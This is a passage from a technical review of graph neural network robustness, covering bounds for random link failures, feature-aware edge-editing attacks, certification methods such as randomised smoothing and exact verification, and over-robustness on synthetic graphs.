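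A bound could be sharper still if it used the attention that the changed neighbours receive. Gany and colleagues prove that, for fixed node vectors, the absolute changes in a node's attention weights add up to exactly twice the total weight of the removed neighbours before the edit or of the added neighbours after it, whichever is larger. If a node loses a neighbour with 5 per cent of its attention, the change in its row of attention weights has a length of at most 0.07, one twentieth of the value used in the general bound. They have not yet extended this result to a bound for a whole network, and such a bound would also depend on the trained weights.

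## Average-case stability over random signals and random edge errors

Most of the bounds so far allow for the worst possible input, even if real data never resemble it. Two lines of work replace part of this worst case with an average. One keeps the signal fixed and lets edges fail at random, as in a sensor network whose radio links drop out. The other keeps the edge change fixed and averages over random signals, which suits a model that processes many signals on the same faulty graph.

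### Links that fail at random

Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro (2021), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations*, studied GNNs that run on physical networks. Each sensor or robot computes its own part of the output by exchanging messages with its neighbours. The model trains on the full graph, but in use each edge survives only with probability $p$, independently of the others. The surviving edges change at every exchange, so the filter $\sum_k c_k S^k x$ becomes

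$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k\, S_k S_{k-1}\cdots S_1\, x.$$

For a single exchange with the adjacency matrix, one can calculate the expected damage exactly. Node $i$ loses the values $x_j$ that its failed links would have carried. Adding the variance and the squared mean of this loss over all nodes gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|(S_1-S)x\|^2 = p(1-p)\sum_j d_j x_j^2 + (1-p)^2\|Sx\|^2.$$

If failures are rare, the first term dominates. It is the sum of each node's squared value times its number of links, so large values at well-connected nodes add the most.

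Longer filters are harder to analyse because $S_1, S_2, \dots$ have different eigenvectors. Gao and colleagues define a frequency response with a separate variable for each exchange, $h(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K)=\sum_k c_k\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_k$, and extend the integral Lipschitz condition to it with a constant $C$. The average of the random graphs is $pS$, a uniform shrinking of all edge weights, so the condition matters for the same reason as in the worst-case theory. The theorem is

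$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde u-u\|^2 \le n\alpha C^2(1-p)\,\|x\|^2+O\big((1-p)^2\big),$$

where $u$ and $\tilde u$ are the outputs on the intact and the failing network. The factor $\alpha$ is the maximum degree if $S$ is the adjacency matrix, and 2 if it is the Laplacian. Because the left-hand side is a squared distance, the typical change grows with the square root of the failure probability. Cutting the failure rate from 4 to 1 per cent halves the change that the bound allows.

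The factor $n$ comes largely from the proof, which at one step replaces the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with the sum of all its eigenvalues. For the single exchange above, the exact first-order damage is at most the maximum degree times $(1-p)\|x\|^2$, and the theorem's bound is at least $n$ times as large.

For a network with $L$ layers and $F$ features, the constant grows by a factor of $L^2F^{2L-2}$. With 100 nodes, two layers, 32 features and a failure rate of 3 per cent, the bound is $12{,}288\,\alpha C^2$ times the input's squared size. The squared output on the intact graph is at most 1,024 times the input's squared size, so even with $\alpha=2$ the bound is below this maximum only if $C$ is about 0.2 or less. Doubling the features multiplies the bound by 4, while adding a third layer multiplies it by 2,304. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that a robust design may need fewer,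 wider layers.

They tested this on a network of 100 nodes in five communities, where the model had to find the source of a signal that had spread along the edges. Without failures, a two-layer GNN reached 94 per cent accuracy and a bank of linear filters 86 per cent. With failure rates between 1 and 6 per cent, the GNN lost less accuracy than the linear filters. Going from one layer to two reduced the accuracy loss, contrary to the bound, but further layers increased it. In a second test, 50 robots had to match their velocities by communicating with robots within two metres. The GNN's error again increased less than that of the linear filters, relative to each model's error without failures.

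Gao and colleagues attribute the GNN's advantage partly to activation functions that do not enlarge differences, but a linear filter bank has no activation function that could enlarge them either. Their other explanation, that the GNN was better at the task and so had more room for error, fits both experiments.

The analysis assumes that links fail independently, and correlated failures can cause much larger errors. Suppose a node has ten neighbours with value 1 and each link fails 3 per cent of the time. If the links fail independently, the expected squared loss at that node is 0.38. If one faulty radio cuts all ten links at once, also 3 per cent of the time, it is 3. Gao and colleagues leave correlated failures and added edges to future work.

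### Links that appear as well as disappear

Wang, Ollila and Vorobyov (2022), in *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Sensitivity under Probabilistic Error Model*, allow for added edges. They were responding to an apparent contradiction between signal-processing papers, which tended to report that GNNs are stable, and computer-science papers on attacks, which reported that GNNs are fragile. In their model, each existing edge disappears with probability $\epsilon_1$ and each missing edge appears with probability $\epsilon_2$. Every layer uses the same randomly drawn faulty graph, which suits errors in a stored dataset better than those in a radio network.

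A node with degree $d_u$ in a graph of $N$ nodes then has a random number of changed links,

$$Y_u \sim \mathrm{Bin}(d_u,\epsilon_1)+\mathrm{Bin}(N-d_u-1,\epsilon_2),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(m,q)$ is the number of successes in $m$ independent trials with probability $q$. The largest of these counts is an upper limit on the spectral norm of the change in the adjacency matrix. Wang and colleagues calculate its expected value from the binomial distributions, treating the counts at different nodes as independent. This is not quite correct, because every changed edge adds to two counts. The error is on the safe side, though: the counts tend to rise together, which lowers their expected maximum.

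On Cora, the best-connected paper largely determines the result. If 10 per cent of links disappear at random, most papers lose none, but the best-connected one loses about 17 of its 168, so the limit is about 17. In tests by Gany and colleagues, the spectral norm for random deletions was only 4.23.

The two probabilities have very different effects on a sparse graph. Cora loses about 160 links with $\epsilon_1=0.03$, but gains about 110,000 with $\epsilon_2=0.03$, which adds 81 links to the average paper's four. Wang and colleagues tested $\epsilon_2$ from 0.03 to 0.3 and found that their bound became tighter as the graph grew denser, but few of the links in such a graph are citations.

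For a whole GNN, they prove that the expected change in output is at most

$$B\;\mathbb E\big[\max_u Y_u\big]+D.$$

The constant $B$ depends on the weights, the features and the operator's norm. $D$ accounts for the fact that large graph errors may coincide with large operator norms, and must be estimated by simulation. In experiments on Cora, Wang and colleagues deleted 5 to 30 per cent of the links after training, using 101 random graphs at each deletion rate. As the deletion rate rose, the outputs of GINs changed much faster than those of SGC, a simplified GCN without activation functions between its layers.

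Their bound for the normalised adjacency matrix, which SGC uses, is much weaker. It does not go to zero when the error does, because the proof adds the old and new weights of surviving edges instead of subtracting them. When edges are only deleted, the bound is always at least 2. It is then uninformative, because two normalised adjacency matrices can never be more than 2 apart.

### Random signals and a fixed edge change

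Zhang and colleagues reverse the roles. They fix the original and the perturbed graph and ask how much the output changes on average over the signals that the model will receive. Let $E_g=g(S)-g(\hat S)$ be the change in the filter. For a random signal $X$, the second-moment matrix $K$ has the entries $K_{ij}=\mathbb E[X_iX_j]$. If the mean is zero, these are the variances and covariances of the values at the nodes. The average squared change is then

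$$\mathbb E\,\|E_gX\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E[X_iX_j]\,(E_g^\top E_g)_{ij}$$
$$=\langle K,\;E_g^\top E_g\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The first line writes out the squared length and takes the average inside the sum, and the second inserts the definition of $K$.

This is an equality rather than a bound, and it holds for any distribution with finite second moments and for edge changes of any size, without a Lipschitz condition. It also limits how often the change can be far above average. For example, at most one signal in ten can have a squared change at least ten times the mean.

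The average can be far below the worst case. If a signal of unit length points in a random direction, then $K=I/n$ and the formula gives an average squared change of $\|E_g\|_F^2/n$. For the deletion of one edge from Cora's adjacency matrix, this is $2/2708\approx0.0007$, compared with 1 for the worst signal of unit length. The gap is large because the worst signal is concentrated on the two nodes that lost their link, where a random signal has very little energy.

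Real signals have more energy in some directions than in others, and $K$ describes this distribution. Zhang and colleagues include a common model of smooth signals in which, apart from noise, the component with Laplacian eigenvalue $\lambda$ has variance $1/\lambda$. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 0.5 and 10, where all edge weights grow by 10 per cent, if both components have the same size, the squared change at 10 is 400 times the squared change at 0.5. For smooth signals it is only 20 times as large on average, because they have little energy at high frequencies. The integral Lipschitz condition restricts steep responses at high frequencies whether or not the data have any energy there.

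### How correlated features make some edits worse

For the adjacency filter, which replaces each node's value with the sum over its neighbours, the formula splits into contributions from single edges and from pairs of edges that share a node. Suppose every node's value has variance 1 and mean 0, and someone adds the edges $u$–$v$ and $u$–$w$. The sum at $u$ changes by $X_v+X_w$, while the sums at $v$ and $w$ each change by $X_u$. The expected squared change is

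$$\mathbb E(X_v+X_w)^2+2\,\mathbb E X_u^2 = (2+2K_{vw})+2 = 4+2K_{vw}.$$

If the values at $v$ and $w$ have a correlation of 0.8, the result is 5.6, because the two new neighbours change the value at $u$ in the same direction. If the correlation is −0.8, their effects mostly cancel and the result is 2.4. Two added edges with no node in common give 4, whatever the correlations.

If one edge appears and the other disappears, the sign of the pair term reverses. Replacing a neighbour with a similar one gives 2.4, and replacing it with an opposite one gives 5.6. Linked nodes often have similar features, so replacing links within a community with links to another community is an effective attack. An older heuristic called DICE does this, and Zhang and colleagues propose that the formula explains why it works. Unlike DICE, the formula needs only the features, not community labels.

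The effect grows quickly when many edge changes involve the same node. In MUTAG, each atom's features are a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its element. With the adjacency filter, linking one carbon atom to five others changes its neighbour sum by 5 in the carbon position, for a squared change of 25. The five others each change by 1, for a total of 30. Joining ten carbon atoms in five separate pairs also adds five links, but the total would be only 10.

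The Laplacian filter compares each node with its neighbours, so what counts is the average squared difference $R(u,v)=\mathbb E(X_u-X_v)^2$. A changed edge contributes $2R(u,v)$ on its own, which is zero if the two nodes always have the same value. Two edits that share the node $u$ add or subtract

$$R(u,v)+R(u,w)-R(v,w),$$

with a plus sign if both are additions or both are deletions. Zhang and colleagues argue that this expression is never negative, by the triangle inequality, and that damaging edits at a node should therefore be of the same type. But the triangle inequality holds for distances and not for their squares. If the values at $u$, $v$ and $w$ are always 0, 1 and −1, the expression is $1+1-4=-2$. Adding both edges then gives a total squared change of 2, while adding one and deleting the other gives 6. Their advice is sound when $v$ and $w$ resemble each other, but can fail when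 they differ in opposite directions from $u$.

### The bound for several layers

With activation functions between the layers, the exact formula no longer applies to the whole network. Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound instead. They assume that the $d$ columns of the feature matrix are independent draws from the same distribution, and that neither the old nor the new filter has a spectral norm above $C$. For ReLU layers with weight matrices $W^{(l)}$, the expected squared change is at most

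$$d\,C^{2L-2}\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|^2\Big((L-1)\,\|E_g\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(K)+\langle K,E_g^\top E_g\rangle\Big).$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(K)$ is the expected squared length of a signal. The second term in the large brackets is the exact formula for a filter and covers the error from the first layer. The first term covers the errors from later layers. It uses the worst case for each of them, because the distribution of the signals is no longer known after the first activation function.

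The bound is incorrect as printed because one step of the proof replaces $\|a+b\|^2$ with $\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2$, which can be smaller. A counterexample has four nodes, all linked to one another and each with value 1, and two layers that sum over neighbours with all weights equal to 1. Removing two edges that share no node lowers every output from 9 to 4, so the squared change is $4\times25=100$, but the bound is only 72. Multiplying the bound by $L$ corrects it and gives 144 in this example.

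The second term is at most $\|E_g\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(K)$, so after the correction, $L$ times the expression in large brackets lies between $L(L-1)\,\|E_g\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(K)$ and $L^2\,\|E_g\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(K)$. The upper limit is the square of the worst-case bound of Kenlay and colleagues. Knowing the correlations can therefore lower the squared bound by at most a factor of 2 for two layers and 1.25 for five. The printed version seems to offer a larger improvement because it leaves out part of the sum.

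The exact formula remains useful for linear models. SGC applies a single filter, a power of the normalised adjacency matrix, so substituting the change in that power into the formula gives an exact result at any depth.

### An attack that uses the features

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to build the Prob-PGD attack, which looks for the $m$ edge changes that maximise $\langle K,E_g^\top E_g\rangle$. Like PR-BCD, it assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to pairs of nodes and adjusts them by gradient steps, but it then changes the pairs with the largest numbers instead of sampling which pairs to change. It needs the graph, the features and the type of filter, but not the labels or the trained weights.

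In these tests, the "average" is computed from known features rather than random signals. The researchers estimated $K$ from the feature columns of the graph under attack, and summing $xx^\top$ over those columns turns the formula into the actual squared change of the filter's output on that graph. Prob-PGD therefore searches for the edits that change the output most for those features. Wst-PGD, the main method it is compared with, searches for the edits that change the output most for the worst possible signal, whether or not the features resemble that signal.

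On six types of graph, including artificial graphs, a karate club network and a protein, Prob-PGD changed the outputs of both the adjacency and Laplacian filters the most overall. The researchers also tested five-layer GCNs with random weights on artificial graphs of 100 nodes. Prob-PGD still caused the largest change in every layer, but the difference between it and the other methods shrank with depth. The researchers suggest that their bound becomes looser in deeper networks, and that deep GCNs tend to make all embeddings alike.

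On MUTAG, Prob-PGD's edits lowered a trained GCN's accuracy from 70.0 to 42.9 per cent, while the same number of random changes left it at 73.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe the budget as 5 per cent of edges, but their experimental details define it as up to 5 per cent of $n^2$. That allows 16 changes to a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, so these perturbations are not chemically small.

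On Cora, each method changed 1,000 edges, equivalent to about 18 per cent of the citation links. The table gives averages over ten trained models, with drift measured in the Frobenius norm.

| Edits on Cora | GCN accuracy | GCN drift | GIN accuracy | GIN drift | SGC accuracy | SGC drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | – | 74.9% | – | 80.3% | – |
| Random | 78.3% | 93 | 71.8% | 974 | 78.1% | 136 |
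| Wst-PGD | 78.5% | 97 | 73.8% | 16,901 | 78.3% | 151 |
| Prob-PGD | 77.9% | 106 | 56.7% | 43,565 | 77.5% | 160 |

The GIN lost 18 points under Prob-PGD and the GCN lost only 2, probably because only the GCN normalises its sums over neighbours. Prob-PGD harmed the GCN barely more than random editing did.

Drift is a poor guide to accuracy here, even within one architecture. Wst-PGD moved the GIN's embeddings 17 times as far as random edits did, but lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 3.2 for random edits. The same reversal appears for the GCN and SGC, although those differences are too small to mean much. A plausible explanation is that drift sums squared changes over all nodes, so a few nodes can account for nearly all of it, while accuracy weights every test paper equally. Wst-PGD maximises a spectral norm, which favours edits concentrated at one node, whereas random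 edits touch about half the papers in Cora.

Edge edits chosen for the worst-case signal can also change the embeddings of real data less than random edits do. On MUTAG, Wst-PGD moved the GCN's embeddings by 1.95, compared with 2.24 for random edits. On the protein dataset ENZYMES, the figures were 11.5 and 15.3.

### What an average hides from someone facing an attacker

A stability bound that assumes random link failures is of little use to someone who expects an attack. An attacker can cut a sensor's only link every time, even if that link would fail at random only 1 per cent of the time.

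An average over signals similarly understates the possible damage if the attacker can alter features as well as edges. On Cora, when an edge is deleted, the squared change for the most affected signal is more than a thousand times the average. Zhang and colleagues reply that their framework includes the worst case, since the distribution can put all its probability on the worst signal. Then $K=vv^\top$, where $v$ is the unit signal that $E_g$ enlarges most, and the formula gives $\|E_g\|^2$, the usual worst-case value.

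The reply is mathematically correct, but an average estimated from data is still not a guarantee. The worst signal depends on which edges change, so a single distribution cannot represent it for every possible edit. A guarantee for all signals of unit length requires maximising over every $K$ with trace 1, which gives the worst-case bound again. The average is more informative when the features are known and the attacker can change only edges. Then $K$ describes the actual data, and the remaining task is to find the most harmful edits, as Prob-PGD tries to do.

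The formula sums the squared output changes over the whole graph, so it doesn't show how they are distributed among the nodes. On Cora, where each node is a paper, an average squared change of 0.01 per paper could mean a slight change at every paper, or a squared change of about 27 at one paper and none at the other 2,707.

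## Guarantees that a predicted label will not change

The bounds on drift mostly add up changes over the whole graph, but a predicted label depends only on the scores of one node. Suppose an edit changes a node's score vector by $e$, whose Euclidean length is at most $r$. The margin between classes $a$ and $b$ then changes by

$$|e_a-e_b|\le\sqrt2\,\|e\|\le\sqrt2\,r.$$

The worst case occurs when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. With a margin of 0.6, the predicted label therefore cannot change if $r$ is below $0.6/\sqrt2\approx0.42$.

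In practice, a bound for the whole graph seldom gives an $r$ small enough to certify a prediction. Take a two-layer GCN with 16 features in every layer, including the output, and weight matrices of spectral norm 1. The bound of Kenlay and colleagues limits the change in output from one rewiring among four nodes with 99 links each to $\sqrt{16}\cdot2\cdot0.02=0.16$, which would certify every prediction with a margin above 0.23. But under the same assumptions, the Frobenius norm of the whole output is at most 4. If that norm is spread equally over Cora's 2,708 papers, each score vector has length at most 0.08 and each margin is at most 0.11, so the bound certifies none of the predictions. Methods designed for certification therefore bound the margin of a single node or graph.

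### Convex relaxation for changed features

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, developed the first certificates for GCNs. The features are words that are present (1) or absent (0), and the attacker may flip at most $q$ of them per node and $Q$ in total. If $f(\tilde X)_c$ is the target node's score for class $c$ with altered features $\tilde X$, the worst-case margin between the predicted class $y^*$ and another class $y$ is

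$$m(y^*,y)=\min_{\tilde X}\left[f(\tilde X)_{y^*}-f(\tilde X)_{y}\right].$$

If this is positive for every other class, no permitted change alters the label.

The exact minimum is hard to find because the features are whole numbers and the ReLU has a kink. Zügner and Günnemann therefore solve an easier problem whose minimum is never higher than the true one. They calculate a lower limit $R$ and an upper limit $S$ on the input of each ReLU. If the limits have opposite signs, the easier problem allows any output that is at least 0, at least as large as the input, and no higher than the straight line from 0 at input $R$ to $S$ at input $S$. With $R=-1$, $S=3$ and an input of 1, the correct output is 1, but the easier problem allows anything from 1 to 1.5. It also allows fractional features. The result is a linear program, and any valid solution to its companion problem, the dual, gives a lower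 limit on the margin. One pass with default values is usually enough. Optimising the dual instead would have raised the largest certified $Q$ on Cora-ML by only 0.54 on average.

A relaxation can miss labels that are in fact safe. Suppose an isolated node has one feature $x$, and its margin is

$$0.3+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-x.$$

The margin is 0.3 for both $x=0$ and $x=1$, so flipping the feature cannot change the label. At $x=0.5$ the formula gives −0.2, so the method gives no certificate. This example contradicts Zügner and Günnemann's claim that allowing fractions never lowers the minimum. Their certificates remain valid because the relaxed minimum is never higher than the true minimum.

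To find vulnerable nodes, they take the feature changes obtained from the relaxed problem and run them through the original GCN. If the label changes, this proves that the node is not robust. At most 30 per cent of nodes on any of the three datasets could not be proved either robust or non-robust. The table gives the share of nodes with a certificate for $Q=12$, with $q$ set to 1 per cent of the number of features. The robust version was trained to keep the lower limit on the margin above a set value.

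| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 4,715 | 17% | 76% | 67% / 68% |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 8,416 | 54% | 91% | 83% / 83% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 15% | 63% | 86% / 86% |

After ordinary training, the method found successful attacks on about two thirds of the nodes in Citeseer and a quarter of those in Cora-ML. Roughly a sixth of the nodes in Citeseer and a fifth of those in Cora-ML remained undecided.

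A certified label can still be wrong, in which case no permitted change can correct it. On Citeseer, the robust GCN correctly classified 99 per cent of the labelled nodes, which make up a tenth of the graph, and 68 per cent of the rest, or about 71 per cent overall. Since 76 per cent of the nodes had a certificate, at least 5 per cent of all nodes had a certified label that was wrong.

This relaxation does not cover changed edges, which alter the matrix that mixes the neighbours' vectors. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) addressed changes to the graph structure, but only for node classification and a small class of models.

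### Randomised smoothing for features and edges

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) presents a method that makes many random copies of the input, classifies each with the GNN and returns the most common label. In each copy, each existing word or edge is deleted with probability $p_-$ and each missing one is added with probability $p_+$. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to a single run of the GNN. The method does not analyse the GNN's layers, so it works for any architecture, including the GAT, and for graph classification.

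One of their settings for word features was $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$. Suppose that 925 of 1,000 random copies vote for class A. With 99 per cent confidence, the true share of A votes is then above 0.90. If an attacker adds one word to a paper, the certificate has to allow for the worst way in which the votes could depend on that word:

1. The word is missing from 99 per cent of the copies of the original input.
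2. It is missing from only 60 per cent of the copies of the altered input, where the noise has deleted it again.
3. In the worst case, all A votes come from copies without the word. The share of A then falls to $0.90\times0.60/0.99\approx0.55$.

Class A keeps its majority, so the label is safe against one added word. With two added words, the share could fall to $0.90\times0.60^2/0.99^2\approx0.33$, so there is no certificate. The same calculation certifies the label against up to three deleted words. Deletions are easier to certify because the noise already removes most words, so any given word is missing from most of the copies that vote.

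Bojchevski and colleagues could certify a GCN's labels against larger changes when they used different probabilities for adding and deleting words. With $p_-=p_+=0.1$, they could certify the labels against 2.0 added or 2.0 deleted words on average. With $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, the averages rose to 3.4 additions or 10.0 deletions. They used a million random copies for these certificates.

Added edges are much harder to certify against, because even $p_+=0.01$ would add about 28 random links to each paper in Cora-ML. In an experiment that combined edge and feature changes, Bojchevski and colleagues used $p_+=0.00002$ and $p_-=0.4$ for the edges. At these values, a certificate against one deleted edge requires 80 per cent of the votes, but one against an added edge requires more than 99.998 per cent. They found additions the hardest case, which they attributed to the low degree of most nodes.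 They concluded that none of the three architectures they tested was really robust, especially to edge changes.

*AuditVotes* (2025) extends this method with graph augmentation and a conditional form of smoothing. Its proof is again based on the worst classifier that fits the observed votes, and it certifies a label if the top class still beats the runner-up under that classifier. A failed certificate of this kind shows only that some possible classifier with the same vote shares would change its label, though the actual GNN may not.

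### Exact verification

An exact verifier either proves that a label is safe or produces a graph that changes it. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) assign a variable to each edge that may change, equal to 1 if the edge changes and 0 if it does not. Constraints describe the budgets for these changes and every layer of the GNN. The result is a mixed-integer program, a problem that combines whole-number variables with continuous ones. A solver then searches for a permitted graph on which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

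The search is faster if the verifier can rule out most values in advance. In one example, a node averages over three neighbours, and the attacker can disconnect two of them and connect two new ones. The lower limit on the average is −1.67 if the calculation ignores the attacker's budget, but 0.5 if it accounts for a budget of one change. The verifier, GNNev, passes such limits from layer to layer. It first gives the solver only the last layer and the limits on its inputs. If the solver finds no way to change the label, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and runs the solver again.

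Liu and colleagues tested three-layer GraphSAGE models with a limit of 300 seconds per prediction on one processor core. For models that sum over neighbours and a budget of two deleted edges, GNNev settled every case on Cora within 40 seconds and every case on Citeseer within 120. An earlier verifier, from *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024), exceeded the time limit on five Citeseer cases. This comparison used the earlier tool's easier test, which checks the predicted class against only one other class.

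The protein graphs of ENZYMES were much harder, and some cases remained unsolved. In node classification, GNNev can often finish without including distant nodes, but a prediction for a whole graph depends on all nodes from the start.

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) replaces the general solver with a search that fixes one uncertain edge at a time and drops a branch as soon as the limits determine the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this tool, RobLight, is faster than their own, GNNev, but RobLight handles only edge changes, while GNNev also handles feature changes.

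The verifier is exact only for the edges on its list. For deletions, Liu and colleagues could list every existing edge. For additions, they sampled a few candidates per node, so a proof of robustness does not cover other new edges. If the verifier runs out of time, the result is undecided.

The verifier also found many real weaknesses. Models that average over neighbours were more vulnerable than those that take a sum or a maximum. On an Amazon fraud detection dataset, changing only the username length, within a range of 1 to 10, changed an averaging model's prediction for 29.1 per cent of the tested nodes. On MUTAG, adding or deleting one edge caused such a model to wrongly predict mutagenic activity in 12.7 per cent of cases, although some of the altered graphs were not valid molecules.

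### Votes from separate parts of the graph

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) obtains certificates by counting votes, without random noise. It assigns each edge to one of $T$ subgraphs using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of the edge's two nodes into a number. Each subgraph keeps all nodes and features but only the edges assigned to it. The GNN classifies the target in each subgraph, and the most common label wins. Since each edge belongs to only one subgraph, adding or deleting an edge can change at most one vote.

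If class A has 41 of 60 votes and class B has 19, changing ten edges can at worst reduce the result to 31 to 29. An eleventh could produce a tie, which a fixed rule decides. In general, if the top two classes have $n_a$ and $n_b$ votes, the label is safe against about $(n_a-n_b)/2$ changed edges. The proof involves no sampling, so the guarantee holds with certainty. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses the same kind of vote count when the attacker alters the training graph.

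An injected node is a problem for this scheme because its links may fall into many subgraphs. Li and Wang's second version treats each link as two directed edges and puts all edges that leave a node into the same subgraph. An injected node can then influence others in only one subgraph, however many links it has.

With this method, Li and Wang report certified node accuracy of about 70 per cent for 200 changes and certified graph accuracy of about 60 per cent for 10 changes. Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are correct and provably stable. They also ran the method on an Amazon co-purchasing graph with 2 million nodes and 51 million edges, far larger than any graph an exact verifier has handled.

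These budgets are much larger than the two deletions in the exact tests, but protection against 200 changed edges requires a lead of about 400 votes and therefore at least 400 subgraphs. A paper with four citation links has a link in at most four of them, and in the rest the GNN has to classify it by its own words alone. The certificate for a node with few links is therefore strong largely because most of the votes don't use the graph, just as a model that never used edges would be safe against any number of edge changes.

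### Edits that change the correct label

All these methods treat any change in the predicted label as a failure. Researchers can usually see that an altered image still shows the same object, but nobody can check a large graph by eye. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, argue that many edits within the usual budgets change the correct label, so a good model should change its prediction too.

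One approach compares the model with a reference classifier that stands in for the correct answer. Suppose both give the same label on the original graph. An edit that changes only the model's label is an adversarial example in the usual sense. If an edit changes only the reference label, the model is over-robust. A classifier that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever the reference label changes.

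The correct reference is unknown for real data, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs. Each had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. The probability of a link was 0.63 per cent between two nodes of the same class and 0.15 per cent between two nodes of different classes, which gives each node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. The features of each class followed a bell curve around a different mean. Because the researchers knew all these probabilities, they could calculate the most likely class of a newly added node from its features, its links and the labels of the other nodes.

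Each link to a node of one class multiplies the odds of that class by about $0.63/0.15=4.2$. If a node has three links to class A and one to class B, and its features favour neither, the odds are about 18 to 1 for A. Two more links to class B make the odds even, and a third changes the correct answer by making B about four times as likely as A.

Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features, and recorded how often the most likely class changed. The columns of the table differ in how informative the features are, measured by the best accuracy a classifier can reach without using the edges.

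| Added edges | Features alone: 59.0% | Features alone: 76.5% | Features alone: 92.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 19.8% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 38.2% | 14.3% |
| Node's degree | 60.0% | 49.1% | 21.9% |
| Node's degree plus two | 100% | 92.9% | 51.7% |

The last row shows the budget that Nettack used. On graphs like these, an attacker with that budget can change the correct label of most nodes, so a model whose predictions stay the same under every such attack is often wrong about the altered graph.

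All the GNNs that Gosch and colleagues tested were over-robust, meaning that they kept some predictions even after edge changes had altered the node's most likely class. For each model, the researchers counted how many edge changes a prediction withstood, relative to the node's degree, and how many of those came after that point. With the least informative features in the table and up to as many edge changes as the node's degree, 30.3 per cent of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, cut this share to 20.9 per cent without reducing accuracy.

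The size of the effect depends on the attack. It was 30.3 per cent for edits that add neighbours chosen for their similar features, which hardly affect a GCN's predictions, and 11.4 per cent for Nettack. The reference classifier also has the advantage of using the other nodes' true labels at test time, while an ordinary GNN receives only features and edges. Some over-robustness may therefore reflect the GNN's lack of these labels. The improvement from label propagation fits this explanation.

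In Cora-ML, a GCN's predictions for papers with a single link typically withstood more than ten added links to another class. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness, but they could not measure it on real graphs, where they had no reference classifier. They also stress that truly adversarial edits exist within the same budgets, so their results do not excuse the fragility of GNNs. Counting only robustness to edits that preserve the correct class did not change the ranking of the models under strong attacks, but could change it considerably under weak ones.

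Whether an edit changes the correct label also depends on what the edges represent. If someone adds false citations to a database, a paper on genetics is still about genetics, so its predicted label should stay the same. The calculation on artificial graphs treats every link as genuine, so it does not model the false links that a defender faces. In a molecule, however, the edges are part of the object, and changing the bonds produces a different compound that may have different properties. Edges in a social network can be of either kind. If an attacker takes over an honest account and uses it for fraud, its new connections are real signs that its label has changed, and an over-robust detector would miss them.

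Gosch and colleagues also prove that a model classifying one new node can be robust without losing accuracy. If the reference classifier is the most accurate one possible, then that classifier has no adversarial examples and is never over-robust. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the proof does not establish whether common GNNs can represent such a classifier.

A budget that counts only edges cannot distinguish harmless edits from those that change the correct label, even if the edits must also preserve every node's degree. For example, the degree-preserving rewiring that Kenlay and colleagues studied can replace one edge within class A and one within class B with two edges between the classes. Repeating this can turn a graph whose linked nodes mostly share a label into one whose linked nodes mostly have different labels.

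A limit on the total number of changes is even looser, because an attacker can concentrate them all on a few nodes. Limits relative to each node's degree are more informative, provided the results also show how well the node features alone predict the labels.

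## Properties of the training graph that make a learned model fragile

A graph can make a model's predictions fragile by shaping the weights during training or by supplying the neighbourhoods from which the model computes predictions at test time. On Cora the same graph does both, so a fragile prediction could have either cause.

Zhu and colleagues ran two attacks, each with retraining and with fixed weights, which helps to tell these causes apart. On PubMed, Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on the target nodes from 85.0 to 5.6 per cent, with or without retraining, so the damage came from the neighbourhoods at test time. Metattack, the second attack, aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph by corrupting the training data. With changes equal to 20 per cent of Cora's edges, a retrained GCN fell from 83.1 to 32.0 per cent. With weights trained on the clean graph, most models lost less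 than 2 per cent. Fixed weights are still vulnerable, because Metattack selects its edits for their effect on training, and attacks designed for fixed weights, such as PR-BCD, do far more damage.

### Measuring homophily

The homophily ratio $h$, the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label, is about 0.80 for both Cora and PubMed. If edges were independent of the labels and the $C$ classes were balanced, $h$ would be about $1/C$, so a ratio of 0.5 means strong homophily with seven classes but none with two.

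Adjusted homophily corrects for this. As Gong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily*, define it, the measure is

$$h_{\mathrm{adj}}=\frac{h-\sum_k p_k^2}{1-\sum_k p_k^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to nodes of class $k$. It is 1 if every edge joins nodes of the same class and about 0 if edges ignore the labels. Colakoglu (2024), in *An Experimental Look at the Stability of Graph Neural Networks*, gives 0.77 for Cora and 0.69 for PubMed. The difference arises mainly because PubMed has only three classes.

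### The same edit in two neighbourhoods

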